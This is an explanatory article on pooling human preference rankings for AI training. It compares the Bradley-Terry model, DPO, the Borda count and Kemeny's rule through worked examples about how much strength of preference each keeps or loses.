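# Aggregating human preference rankings for AI training while keeping strength of preference

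## Rankings, strength of preference and how human feedback is collected

In AI training, preference aggregation means combining many people's judgements about a model's responses into one ranking or one set of scores. Developers need it because they train chatbots partly on human opinion. They show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people choose. People disagree, and a developer who trains one model for everybody settles their disagreements, even without deliberately choosing a method. Economists and mathematicians have worked on the same problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections, in a field called social choice theory.

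Most of the judgements that developers train on record which response a person prefers but not by how much. One annotator (a person who judges responses, usually for pay) may find a response slightly better phrased, while another thinks the alternative could put someone in hospital. Their two comparisons count the same. Some methods of pooling comparisons try to infer strength of preference from the rankings, others ignore it, and a few researchers have asked annotators for it directly.

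### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors. They first wrote sample responses, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

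OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It stands in for the annotators, since it can score responses no human has seen. In the last stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model is accurate only on responses that resemble its training data.

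Any two of OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it is for such an open-ended task, but it still means disagreement on more than a quarter of the comparisons. Disagreements are not always minor. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged every pair and marked the better response as slightly or significantly better. In about 39% of the pairs, the annotators split over which response was better and at least one of them thought the difference was significant.

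MultiPref is unusual in collecting four opinions on each pair, but asking for a grade is common. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes a graded scale as the most common way to collect preferences. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early work used eight points to rule out ties. Most teams then discard the grade, and with it the information about strength of preference, and train only on the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

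Lambert describes RLHF as one of several stages in current model training, alongside training on problems with checkable answers. AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people supplied when InstructGPT was trained. The developers of the latest models have not made public how they balance the two sources, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. When an AI judge picks the better of two responses, the record omits how much better it is, just as it does when a person chooses.

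### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, a developer has to assume something about how the two are related. The usual assumption is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) for the score of response x, and take the prompt as given. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the chance that an annotator prefers x to y at

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

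This is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Inverting the formula gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds, so if 55 people in 100 prefer x, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

Training consists of looking for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison the developer computes a penalty,

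$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and adjusts the network to bring the average penalty down. A model that scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one pays 0.13 for that comparison. A model that has them the wrong way round by 2 points pays 2.13. Nobody has to tell the network what any response is worth.

The drawback is that the penalty doesn't set a zero point for the scores. It depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every response to one prompt doesn't change it, even if every response to another prompt gets 50. OpenAI chose a zero point by convention, setting the average score of its contractors' own sample responses to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. Only the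 score differences might be meaningful, and how to interpret them is a harder question.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the last stage of RLHF, in which a language model seeks high scores while staying near a reference model. This problem has a known solution. If π_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model produces response x, then the ideal trained model produces x with a probability π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Solving for the score gives

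$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + c$$

where c is the same for every response to the prompt. It is very hard to compute c, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, and in a difference c cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the log ratios in place of the scores in the penalty above and trained the language model on the comparisons directly. In effect, a response's score is now how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the reference model was. This method, direct preference optimization or DPO, does away with the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It keeps the comparisons and it keeps Bradley-Terry, so it inherits whatever they leave out.

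There are two ways to understand the probability in the formula. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the customary one, in which each pair of responses has a fixed probability of going one way and disagreement among annotators is noise around it. A 55–45 split then shows that the two responses are nearly equally good and that people waver between them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the probability as the share of a population that prefers one response, so the same split may mean that 55% of people firmly prefer x and 45% firmly prefer y. The data and the fitted scores are identical either way, but on the second view the developer is pooling the preferences of people who want different things and has to justify how it does so.

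### Utilities, rankings and the pairwise matrix

Describing what pooling loses requires a measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Economists use utility, a number for how good an option is for a particular person. The gap between one person's utilities for two options is the strength of her preference. If x is worth .50 to someone, y .45 and z .40, then she prefers x to y exactly as much as she prefers y to z.

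Feedback is ordinal if it records which option a person prefers but not by how much. A choice between two responses is ordinal, and so is a full ranking of nine. Cardinal feedback gives a number for how much better one option is than another. Annotators' grades on a five-point scale fall somewhere between the two, since "much better" is stronger than "better" but the scale doesn't specify by how much.

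Voting theory usually starts from a profile, the full list of everyone's rankings. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines a social choice function as one that takes a profile and returns one winner, and a social welfare function as one that takes a profile and returns a ranking for the whole group. The pairwise matrix is a more compressed record, a table showing what share of people prefer each option in every pair. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey need only this table.

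Developers rarely have complete rankings. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that a voter in the textbook setting ranks every candidate on a short, fixed list. An annotator sees only a few of an endless number of possible responses, different annotators see different ones, and the developer wants scores for responses that none of them saw. Real datasets therefore contain only a small sample of the possible pairwise comparisons. Complete rankings are still worth studying, because a rule that loses strength of preference when it has everyone's full ranking will not recover it from a sparser sample of the same rankings.

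### Two quantities called a margin

The word "margin" turns up constantly in this literature, and it has two meanings that are easy to run together.

Meta's Llama 2 models supply an example of the first. Its developers kept the annotators' grades and changed the training penalty to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

where m is larger the more the annotator preferred the chosen response. In Lambert's illustration, an annotator who gives one response 5 out of 5 and the other 2 produces a margin of 3. The reward model then has to put more distance between the two scores to earn the same low penalty. (Meta dropped the term for Llama 3, having seen diminishing improvements from it after scaling up.) This margin belongs to one person judging one pair. It is a report of strength of preference.

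Halpern and colleagues use "majority margin" differently, to mean the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. The same difference counted in people is the head-count margin. It describes a group and does not measure how strongly anyone in it feels.

Suppose 100 annotators all prefer x to y, and each values x at .51 and y at .50. Another 100 also all prefer x, but each values x at 1.0 and y at .10. The head-count margin is 100 in both groups, but choosing x over y adds 1 unit of total utility for the first group and 90 for the second. If annotators only pick the response they prefer, the two groups produce identical comparisons, pairwise matrices and reward models.

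The Bradley-Terry formula makes the confusion tempting, because it converts a share of choices into a gap between scores, and a gap between scores looks like a strength. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to this with a pair of cases. In the first, two responses are the same except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better response in both cases, so the formula assigns both improvements the same importance. (Whitfill and Slocum have in mind a single developer weighing improvements on different prompts, not a population to be pooled, but the information that goes missing is the same.)

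The formula can be defended. People hesitate and make mistakes, presumably more often when two options are close in value to them. If so, a lopsided vote is some evidence of a large difference, and asking the same person repeatedly would gradually reveal her strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually hold only one comparison for any given pair, so there is no frequency to observe. But a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, which weakens their reply. The spelling mistake is the better objection, because once a difference is plain enough that nobody gets it wrong, raising the stakes further doesn't change the choices.

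### One hundred annotators and three responses

Leaving out strength of preference could not have changed the outcome in the two groups above, because everyone agreed on which response was better, but it can when people disagree. Suppose 100 annotators judge three responses to a question about a common painkiller. Response A is short and gives the dose. B adds a general caution, and C adds a full list of the medicines that interact badly with the drug. Most of the annotators care little which response they get, but 15 of them take a medicine on the list.

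| Annotators | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A over B over C | .50 | .45 | .40 |
| 30 | B over C over A | .40 | .50 | .45 |
| 15 | C over B over A | 0 | .10 | 1.00 |
| **Total over all 100** | | **39.5** | **41.25** | **50.5** |

Adding up the columns assumes that a tenth of a unit is worth the same to everyone. This assumption, called interpersonal comparability, is contested, but we accept it here without argument. We also assume that annotators make no mistakes, so each comparison follows the annotator's own ranking. Each cell in the pairwise matrix below gives the number of people who prefer the response on the left to the one at the top.

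| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 55 | 55 |
| **B** | 45 | – | 85 |
| **C** | 45 | 15 | – |

The matrix already contains less information than the profile, because different profiles can produce the same matrix. Suppose instead that 45 people rank A over B over C, 10 rank B over A over C, 30 rank B over C over A, 10 rank C over A over B, and 5 rank C over B over A. Every cell of the matrix stays the same, but only 45 people now rank A first, compared with a majority of 55 in the original profile.

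Bradley-Terry scores also cannot reproduce the matrix exactly. A's 55–45 win over B implies a score gap of about 0.20, and B's 85–15 win over C implies a gap of about 1.73. Together they would put A 1.93 points above C, which corresponds to about 87 people in 100 preferring A, but the actual number is 55. A reward model trained on these comparisons can only fit them approximately, and under idealized conditions its scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

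The chosen response here depends on the aggregation method. Majority rule picks A, which beats each rival 55–45 and is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each other option. Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that reverses the fewest pairwise judgements, also puts A first. The Borda count, which awards points for position in each person's ranking, picks B. Choosing the response with the highest summed utility gives C.

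C's lead in total utility comes entirely from 15 people. By head count, B beats C by 70, the widest margin in the matrix. But the 85 people who prefer B to C do so by .05 each, or 4.25 units in total, while the 15 who prefer C do so by .90 each, or 13.5 units. The difference, 9.25, is C's lead over B in total utility. Summed utility is one standard among several, and someone who thinks every person's preference should count equally, however strong it is, may still choose A. Anyone who wants strength to count needs another source of information, because the matrix doesn't record it.

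Even the full profile of rankings doesn't show which response is best. Suppose every ranking stays the same, but the last 15 annotators don't take any of the listed medicines. They still rank C over B over A, but mildly, with utilities of .50, .45 and .40. The totals become 45.5 for A, 46.5 for B and 43 for C. B is now the best response, and C, which led by a wide margin before, is the worst. Because the rankings are the same for both populations, any rule that picks a single response from rankings alone must pick the same one for both, and it will be wrong for at least one of them. The Borda count picks B, which is right for the second population and wrong for the first, and a developer who has only the rankings cannot know which population produced them.

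## How the Borda count infers strength from position in a ranking

The Borda count awards each option points for its position in every person's ranking and adds them up. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, published the method in 1781. Its supporters value it because the points seem to capture strength of preference, which a majority vote misses. A person who ranks x first and y last probably cares more about the difference than a person who ranks them next to each other, and the Borda count gives the first person's preference more weight.

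### Points and pairwise wins

With three responses, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Among the 100 annotators who judged the painkiller responses, 55 rank A first and 45 rank it last, so A scores 110. B has 30 first places and 70 second places, which gives it 130. C has 15 first places and 30 second places, for a total of 60, so B wins.

The pairwise matrix yields the same totals. The points that one person gives an option equal the number of options she ranks below it, which is also the number of pairwise comparisons it wins in her ranking. Summed over everybody, these points equal the option's total pairwise wins, which is the sum of its row in the matrix. The totals are 55 + 55 = 110 for A, 45 + 85 = 130 for B, and 45 + 15 = 60 for C. Borda scores can therefore be computed without the full profile. The alternative profile in the previous section, in which only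 45 annotators rank A first, has the same matrix and so the same Borda scores.

It may seem odd that a table of head counts could contain any information about strength. The information comes from the comparisons with third options. Write N(x, y) for the number of people who prefer x to y, and B(x) for the Borda score of x. Then

$$B(x) - B(y) = \big[N(x,y) - N(y,x)\big] + \sum_{z \neq x,y} \big[N(x,z) - N(y,z)\big]$$

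The first bracket is the head-count margin. Each term in the sum concerns one other option z, and only people who rank z between x and y affect it. Each of them adds 1 if she ranks x above y and subtracts 1 if she ranks y above x. For A and B, the head-count margin is +10 and the comparisons with C contribute 55 − 85 = −30, so B leads by 20. The −30 comes entirely from the 30 annotators who rank B over C over A. Each of them counts twice against A, while each of the 55 who rank A directly above B counts once in its favour.

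### Why an option in between suggests a stronger preference

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2024) gives a precise argument for this extra weight. He doubts that anyone can verify people's direct reports of how strong their preferences are, so he asks what an observer can learn about that strength from rankings alone.

Suppose the observer knows nothing about a person's utilities for x, y and z except that they come from some joint distribution, and that this distribution is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of the options doesn't change any probability. Then

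$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|u(x)-u(y)| \;\big|\; z \text{ between } x \text{ and } y\,\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\,|u(x)-u(y)| \;\big|\; z \text{ not between}\,\big]$$

Suppose a person prefers x to y, and x, y and z have utilities .9, .6 and .1 in some order. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is .9 − .1 = .8. If z is at the bottom, the gap is .3, and if z is at the top, it is .5. The gap is largest when z has the middle utility, whatever the three numbers are. Exchangeability makes the three arrangements equally likely for each set of numbers, so the average gap over all possible sets is also largest when z is in the middle.

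Exchangeability is a strong assumption about any particular set of options, since an observer usually knows something about them. Maskin defends it by arguing that a society chooses its voting rule before it knows which options will come up, when the labels x, y and z carry no information.

He illustrates the inference with two scenarios. In both, 55% of voters rank y over x over z. The other 45% prefer x to y throughout, and only their placing of z changes. The scores below are for 100 voters. (Maskin uses 3, 2 and 1 points, which adds 100 to every total.)

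| Ranking of the 45% | Ranking of the 55% | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over z over y | y over x over z | 145 | 110 | 45 | x |
| x over y over z | y over x over z | 145 | 155 | 0 | y |

The winner changes even though no voter changes their ranking of x relative to y. Maskin considers this correct. When the 45% rank z between x and y, we have some reason to think they substantially prefer x, perhaps enough to outweigh a larger group. When they rank z last, that reason disappears and the majority prevails.

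The inequality shows that a gap of two places is larger on average than a gap of one, but the Borda count treats it as exactly twice as large, wherever in the ranking it occurs. This is right if utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, because a person's first, second and third choices out of three are then worth .75, .50 and .25 on average. But exchangeability also allows first choices to stand out, so that the average gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third. Points in proportion to the gaps would then be 3, 1 and 0, and among the painkiller responses A would win with 165, against 160 for B and 75 for C. Maskin acknowledges that the observer cannot tell whether a gap at the top of a ranking is larger than a gap at the bottom without knowing more about the distribution. The Borda count therefore assumes that the gaps are equal, which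 is a natural assumption when the distribution is unknown.

The Borda count also compares gaps between people, but the inequality only covers gaps that the same person might have. It doesn't show whether one person's two-place gap is larger than another person's one-place gap. Nitzan and Nitzan point out in *Balancing Democracy* that rules of this type attribute the same utilities to everyone, depending only on rank. In the painkiller example, a gap of .90 and a gap of .05 each count as one point if the two responses are next to each other in the ranking.

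### Maskin's condition and theorem

Maskin's scenarios violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. IIA is one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, and a good reason to require it is that it prevents vote-splitting. Maskin's example is loosely modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places from Kasich. If the 25% moved Rubio to the bottom of their ranking, Kasich would win with 60%.

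In this example, Rubio moves from above both Kasich and Trump to below both in the rankings of the 25%. He is never between them, so the move provides no evidence that anyone's preference between Kasich and Trump has become stronger or weaker. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA or MIIA. If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, with the same number of options between them in both, MIIA requires the group's ranking of x and y to be the same too. This forbids the Rubio effect and rules out runoff voting for the same reason. MIIA permits the reversal in the 45%/55% scenarios because z moves out from between x and y.

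Before Maskin's paper, the mathematician Donald Saari proposed a condition called intensity of binary independence, under which the group's ranking of a pair may depend on how each person ranks the two options and on how many others she puts between them. Maskin lists Saari's work from 1998 among previous variants of IIA, and the textbook chapter *Explaining the Impossible* introduces the criterion alongside Arrow's theorem. An earlier version of Maskin's own condition, in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020), required the same options to lie between x and y in both profiles, whereas the later version requires only the same number of options.

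Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies MIIA together with some milder conditions. His theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a ranking for the group, possibly with ties. The number of options is finite, and individuals cannot rank two options equally. The population is a continuum of infinitely many people, whom the rule can count only as shares of the whole. Under these assumptions, a rule satisfies all seven conditions below if and only if it is the Borda count. Maskin also shows that no condition is redundant by giving, for each one, a rule that fails it but satisfies the rest.

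| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule returns a ranking for every possible profile | Majority rule, because pairwise majorities can form a cycle |
| MIIA | The ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks them and how many options she puts between them | Runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Nothing changes if people exchange rankings with each other | A Borda count that gives some people more weight |
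| Neutrality | Relabelling the options relabels the result in the same way | A Borda count with bonus points for one option |
| Positive responsiveness | If x rises relative to y in someone's ranking, it doesn't fall relative to y in the group's; if they were tied and she now prefers x to y, x moves ahead | A rule that always declares a tie |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups all arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes first when the groups combine | A Borda count that gives extra weight to people in the larger of two camps |
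| Continuity | The profiles in which x does at least as well as y form a closed set, so x cannot fall behind y through gradual changes without a tie on the way | The Borda count with its result altered at one tied profile and its relabellings |

Almost every voting method in use satisfies the theorem's conditions other than MIIA, so MIIA is what sets the Borda count apart. Anyone who accepts the other conditions but wants a different rule has to reject MIIA.

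The exact two-to-one weighting comes from one step of the proof. Suppose a third of people rank x over y over z, a third rank y over z over x, and a third rank z over x over y. If the rule put x ahead of y, then by symmetry it would also have to put y ahead of z and z ahead of x. That would be a cycle, so the rule must declare a tie. In this profile, two thirds of people rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. By MIIA, x and y must tie in every profile with the same shares, wherever z is. So they must tie when two thirds rank x over y over z and one third rank y over z over x, even though this profile has no cycle and x beats each of the others by two to one.

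One person's preference by two places therefore cancels two people's opposite preferences by one place each. As Maskin observes, none of the conditions mentions comparing people's strengths of preference. The comparison follows from imposing the conditions together. The rest of the proof splits any profile in which two options have equal Borda scores into symmetrical pieces like this one, then recombines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

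Without ranking consistency, the other conditions do not single out the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy MIIA but disagree with the Borda count. These rules also satisfy unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, never penalise an option for rising in someone's ranking, and respect unanimous preferences. In one example with 31 voters, 19 rank x one place above y, 4 rank y one place above x, and 8 rank y two places above x, so y leads by 4 + 16 − 19 = 1 Borda point.

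Gendler's rule first divides voters into two groups, according to whether their rankings follow the circular order x, y, z, from any starting point, or its reverse. The 19 and the 8 are in one group, where x leads by 3 points, and the 4 are in the other, where y leads by 4. The rule multiplies each lead by 2 plus the group's share of the voters. This gives x a score of 3 × (2 + 27/31), or about 8.61, and y a score of 4 × (2 + 4/31), or about 8.52, so x wins. Gendler calls this way of combining the groups pathological, but it shows that letting a rule use the number of options ranked between two others doesn't by itself lead to the Borda count.

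The continuum of people is a more practical concern, since real panels of annotators are finite. Maskin used it to ensure that exact ties occur, and left the finite case open. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the characterisation to finitely many voters. In place of continuity, they introduced a new condition that the rule must not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

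### Percentiles in place of utilities

The theorem identifies the Borda count by the conditions it meets, which leaves open how its scores relate to people's utilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, supply an exact answer. Let u_i(x) be person i's utility for x, and let F_i(v) be the share of all options whose utility to her is v or less. If BC(x) is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to a randomly chosen option, then

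$$\mathrm{BC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(x))\big]$$

The quantity inside the brackets is a percentile that measures where one person ranks x among the options, and the Borda score averages it over everybody. (With a short list and no ties, the two sides differ by the same constant for every option, because each option is also compared with itself. This doesn't affect the order.) Total utility would instead average u_i(x) directly.

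With three responses, a first choice has a percentile of 1, a second choice 2/3 and a last choice 1/3. The averages over the 100 annotators are .70 for A, .77 for B and .53 for C, which is the same order the Borda count gives. For the 15 annotators who rank C first, the difference between B and C is .90 in utility and 1/3 in percentile. For the 55 who rank A first, the difference between B and A is only .05 in utility but also 1/3 in percentile. Converting utilities to percentiles makes all differences between adjacent ranks equal, whether they were large or small.

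Ranking more options doesn't solve the problem. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, an average option sits at the 50th percentile of her ranking and one that is one standard deviation better sits at the 84th. Going from two standard deviations above average to three adds the same utility, but moves an option only from about the 98th percentile to nearly the 100th. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore conclude that the Borda count gives too little weight to very high and very low utilities, compared with average utility. For example, an option that would be a disaster for someone scores little worse than one she merely dislikes.

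Whether this is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well-off and don't want to read about grants for low-income students. The few who need the information need it badly, and percentiles understate how badly. But the same compression limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous to cater to. It also puts everyone on the same scale, so a person who feels strongly about everything has no more influence than one who feels mildly about everything. This will appeal to those who distrust comparisons of utility between people.

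### Adding a near-copy

A percentile is relative to a list, so the Borda count's estimate of strength can change when the list does. Suppose the developer adds a response D to the painkiller example. D is identical to A except for one clumsy sentence. All 100 annotators rank D just below A, and each values it .01 less than A. With four responses, the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Annotators | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Points for D |
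|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A over D over B over C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | B over C over A over D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | C over B over A over D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total score** | | **210** | **175** | **105** | **110** |

Before D was added, B led A by 20 points. Now A leads B by 35, though nobody has changed her view of A, B or C. All 100 annotators prefer A to D, which earns A 100 extra points, while only 45 prefer B to D, which earns B 45. The 55 who prefer A to B rank D between them, so their preference now counts double. The other 45 rank D below both, so their preference counts as it did before. The Borda count treats the 55 as if they now cared twice as much about having A instead of B, although the difference to them is still .05.

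The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the Borda count against the general complaint that new options change the result. He argued that such changes are in the nature of the method, because the number of options ranked between two others is a rough measure of strength of preference that becomes less crude as options are added. This is a good answer if the new options are varied. Someone who puts 40 out of 100 assorted responses between x and y has revealed more about the strength of their preference than someone who puts only one between them. But D adds almost nothing to what the annotators have already revealed, and it still changes the measurement.

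The near-copy breaks the assumption behind Maskin's inequality. If D is always worth slightly less than A, the utilities are not exchangeable, and we learn almost nothing from finding D between A and B except that the person prefers A to B. Maskin could still argue that exchangeability holds for someone who chooses a rule before seeing any options, but a developer can see her options, or at least knows how she obtained them. A language model generating nine responses to one prompt may well produce several that differ only in wording.

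A copy can have this effect even if it isn't consistently worse than A. If half the annotators in each group rank D just above A and the other half rank it just below, A gains 50 points and B gains 45, so B's lead falls from 20 to 15. Four such copies produce a tie between A and B, and a fifth puts A in front. A developer could try to remove near-copies before asking for rankings, but she would have to decide how similar is too similar, and she couldn't work that out from the rankings.

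MIIA permits this, even though Maskin shows that it excludes vote-splitting, because of how he defines a spoiler. He works with a fixed list of options and treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom everybody ranks last. A spoiler is then a candidate who changes the order of two others when some voters move him from the bottom of their ranking to the top. This move never puts him between the other two, so under MIIA it cannot change their order.

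When all 100 annotators rank D last, B leads A by 230 points to 210. If D then moves up to just below A, the rankings of the 45 who prefer B stay the same, because D is already last, directly below A. In the other 55 rankings, D moves between A and B. This changes the number of options between A and B, so MIIA no longer requires the group to rank them as before. The freedom that lets a rule respond to strength of preference therefore also lets it respond to D. Here D helps the similar option A, an effect that voting theorists call teaming, whereas in vote-splitting similar options take support from each other. Maskin's 2020 version of MIIA would have allowed a rule to consider which option lay between A and B, but in the later version a near-copy counts as much as any other option.

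### The Condorcet side's reply

Saari's best-known argument for the Borda count is based on groups of people whose rankings cancel out, without reference to strength of preference. If such a group leaves, the result should stay the same. One example is two people with exactly opposite rankings, and few would object to it. The other is three people with the rankings A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Each option comes first, second and last once each, so no option seems to have an advantage. If a rule should ignore these trios as well as opposite pairs, the case for the Borda count is very strong.

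Supporters of Condorcet's approach, which relies on pairwise majorities, accept that opposite pairs of rankings cancel out but deny that the trios do. Two members of the trio prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, so removing all three takes two votes from A and one from B in that contest. The trio is a tie if the rule is supposed to count positions, but it produces three two-to-one majorities if the rule is supposed to count votes between pairs. Saari's premise therefore assumes the conclusion that the Condorcet side disputes.

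Suppose 33 more annotators join the painkiller panel, of whom 11 rank A over C over B, 11 rank C over B over A, and 11 rank B over A over C. Each response gains 33 Borda points, so B still leads A by 20. But 22 of the new annotators prefer B to A and only 11 prefer A to B, so A's 55–45 win over B becomes a 67–66 loss. B also beats C, so it replaces A as the Condorcet winner. Saari considers it a flaw in majority comparisons that people whose views cancel out can change the result. Defenders of the Condorcet approach can reply that the newcomers' views on A and B did not cancel out, since they favoured B by two to one.

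Saari would have a better argument if he appealed to strength of preference instead of balance between positions. If everyone's utilities come from the same exchangeable distribution, a first, a second and a last place add up to the same expected utility for every option, so the trio is a tie in expected total utility. This will persuade someone who wants to add up strengths and thinks people's strengths follow the same pattern. Someone who thinks each person's preference between A and B should count once gets no reason from it to accept the tie.

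Some of the disagreement might be measurable. Nitzan and Nitzan assign a loss to each side's mistakes. When majority rule overrides the Borda order, the loss is the Borda winner's lead as a share of its score. When the Borda count overrides a majority, the loss is the majority's lead as a share of its size. For A and B in the original panel, the loss is 20/130, or about 15%, under majority rule and 10/55, or about 18%, under the Borda count. Giving the two principles equal importance, they find that majority rule has the lower expected loss over possible profiles. But they measure strength in Borda points, so adding a near-copy like D would change the loss from ignoring people's strength of preference without changing anyone's utilities for A and B.

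## How Kemeny's rule and other majority-based rules treat strength

Pairwise majorities can form a cycle, so supporters of the Condorcet approach need a rule that produces a ranking even when it has to overrule some majority. The best-known is Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. It selects the ranking that reverses the fewest of people's pairwise judgements. Each judgement counts once, whether the two options are next to each other in someone's ranking or at opposite ends of it. Unlike the Borda count, the rule does not infer strength from position.

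### Counting reversed judgements

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. For example, A-B-C (short for A over B over C) and B-C-A agree about B and C but disagree about the other two pairs, so the distance between them is 2. With m options, the largest possible distance is m(m − 1)/2, between a ranking and its exact reverse. If person i's ranking is R_i, Kemeny's rule selects the ranking R with the smallest total distance

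$$\sum_i \text{swap}(R_i, R)$$

The 100 annotators who judged the painkiller responses made three pairwise judgements each, or 300 in all. A-B-C matches the judgements of the 55 who prefer A to B, the 55 who prefer A to C and the 85 who prefer B to C, for a total of 195. B-A-C matches 185 judgements and B-C-A matches 175, while none of the other three rankings matches more than 125. Kemeny's rule therefore returns A-B-C.

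Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, writes the same rule in terms of head-count margins, which are all the information it needs. Any ranking has to reverse at least the smaller side of every pair, here 45 + 45 + 15 = 105 judgements. Going against a majority adds its margin to that total. A-B-C goes against no majority. B-A-C goes against A's majority over B, which adds 10. B-C-A also goes against A's majority over C, which adds another 10.

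Under Kemeny's rule, the size of a margin matters only if the majorities form a cycle. Without a cycle, some ranking agrees with every majority, and the rule chooses it whether B beats C by 85–15 or by 51–49. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) takes an example of a cycle from Condorcet, with 60 voters and three policies for reducing crime. More police beats longer prison sentences 33–27, prison beats training for ex-convicts 42–18, and training beats police 35–25. Every ranking goes against at least one of these majorities. The smallest is the one for police over prison, with a margin of 6, so Kemeny's rule overrides it and ranks prison first, training second and police third.

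Kemeny's rule does not account for strength of preference. In the painkiller panel, one annotator values C .90 more than B, and another values B .05 more than C. Reversing either judgement adds one unit to the distance that the rule minimizes. The rule also does not use the indirect evidence of strength that Maskin drew from rankings. In both of his scenarios, 55% of voters prefer y to x. The other 45% rank z between x and y in the first scenario but not in the second. This changes the Borda winner, but Kemeny's rule puts y first in both scenarios.

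This makes Kemeny's rule less sensitive to near-copies. Adding D, the clumsier version of A, changed the Borda winner from B to A but leaves the Kemeny order of A, B and C unchanged. Copies can still change the Kemeny ranking when the majorities form a cycle, and *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) lists the rule as failing independence of clones. Suppose the crime panel considers a second prison policy, which all 60 voters rank just below the original. Putting both prison policies above police now goes against two majorities of 6, for a total of 12. Putting police first goes against only the majority of 10 for training over police, so police moves from last place to first. The rule does guarantee that removing the option at the top or bottom of its ranking leaves the others in the same order.

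### Margins as evidence about a correct order

Although margins do not measure strength of preference, Young justifies adding them up as evidence of which option is better. Condorcet assumed that voters are trying to find out which option is objectively best, and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 100 voters, each right 60% of the time, split 55–45 in favour of A over B. This result is about 58 times as likely if A is better than if B is better ((.6/.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58).

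The argument extends to whole rankings. Suppose one ranking is correct, and each voter judges every pair correctly with the same probability p, independently of other voters and other pairs. If the voters make M pairwise judgements in total and a ranking agrees with s of them, the probability of observing these judgements when that ranking is correct is proportional to

$$p^{s}(1-p)^{M-s}$$

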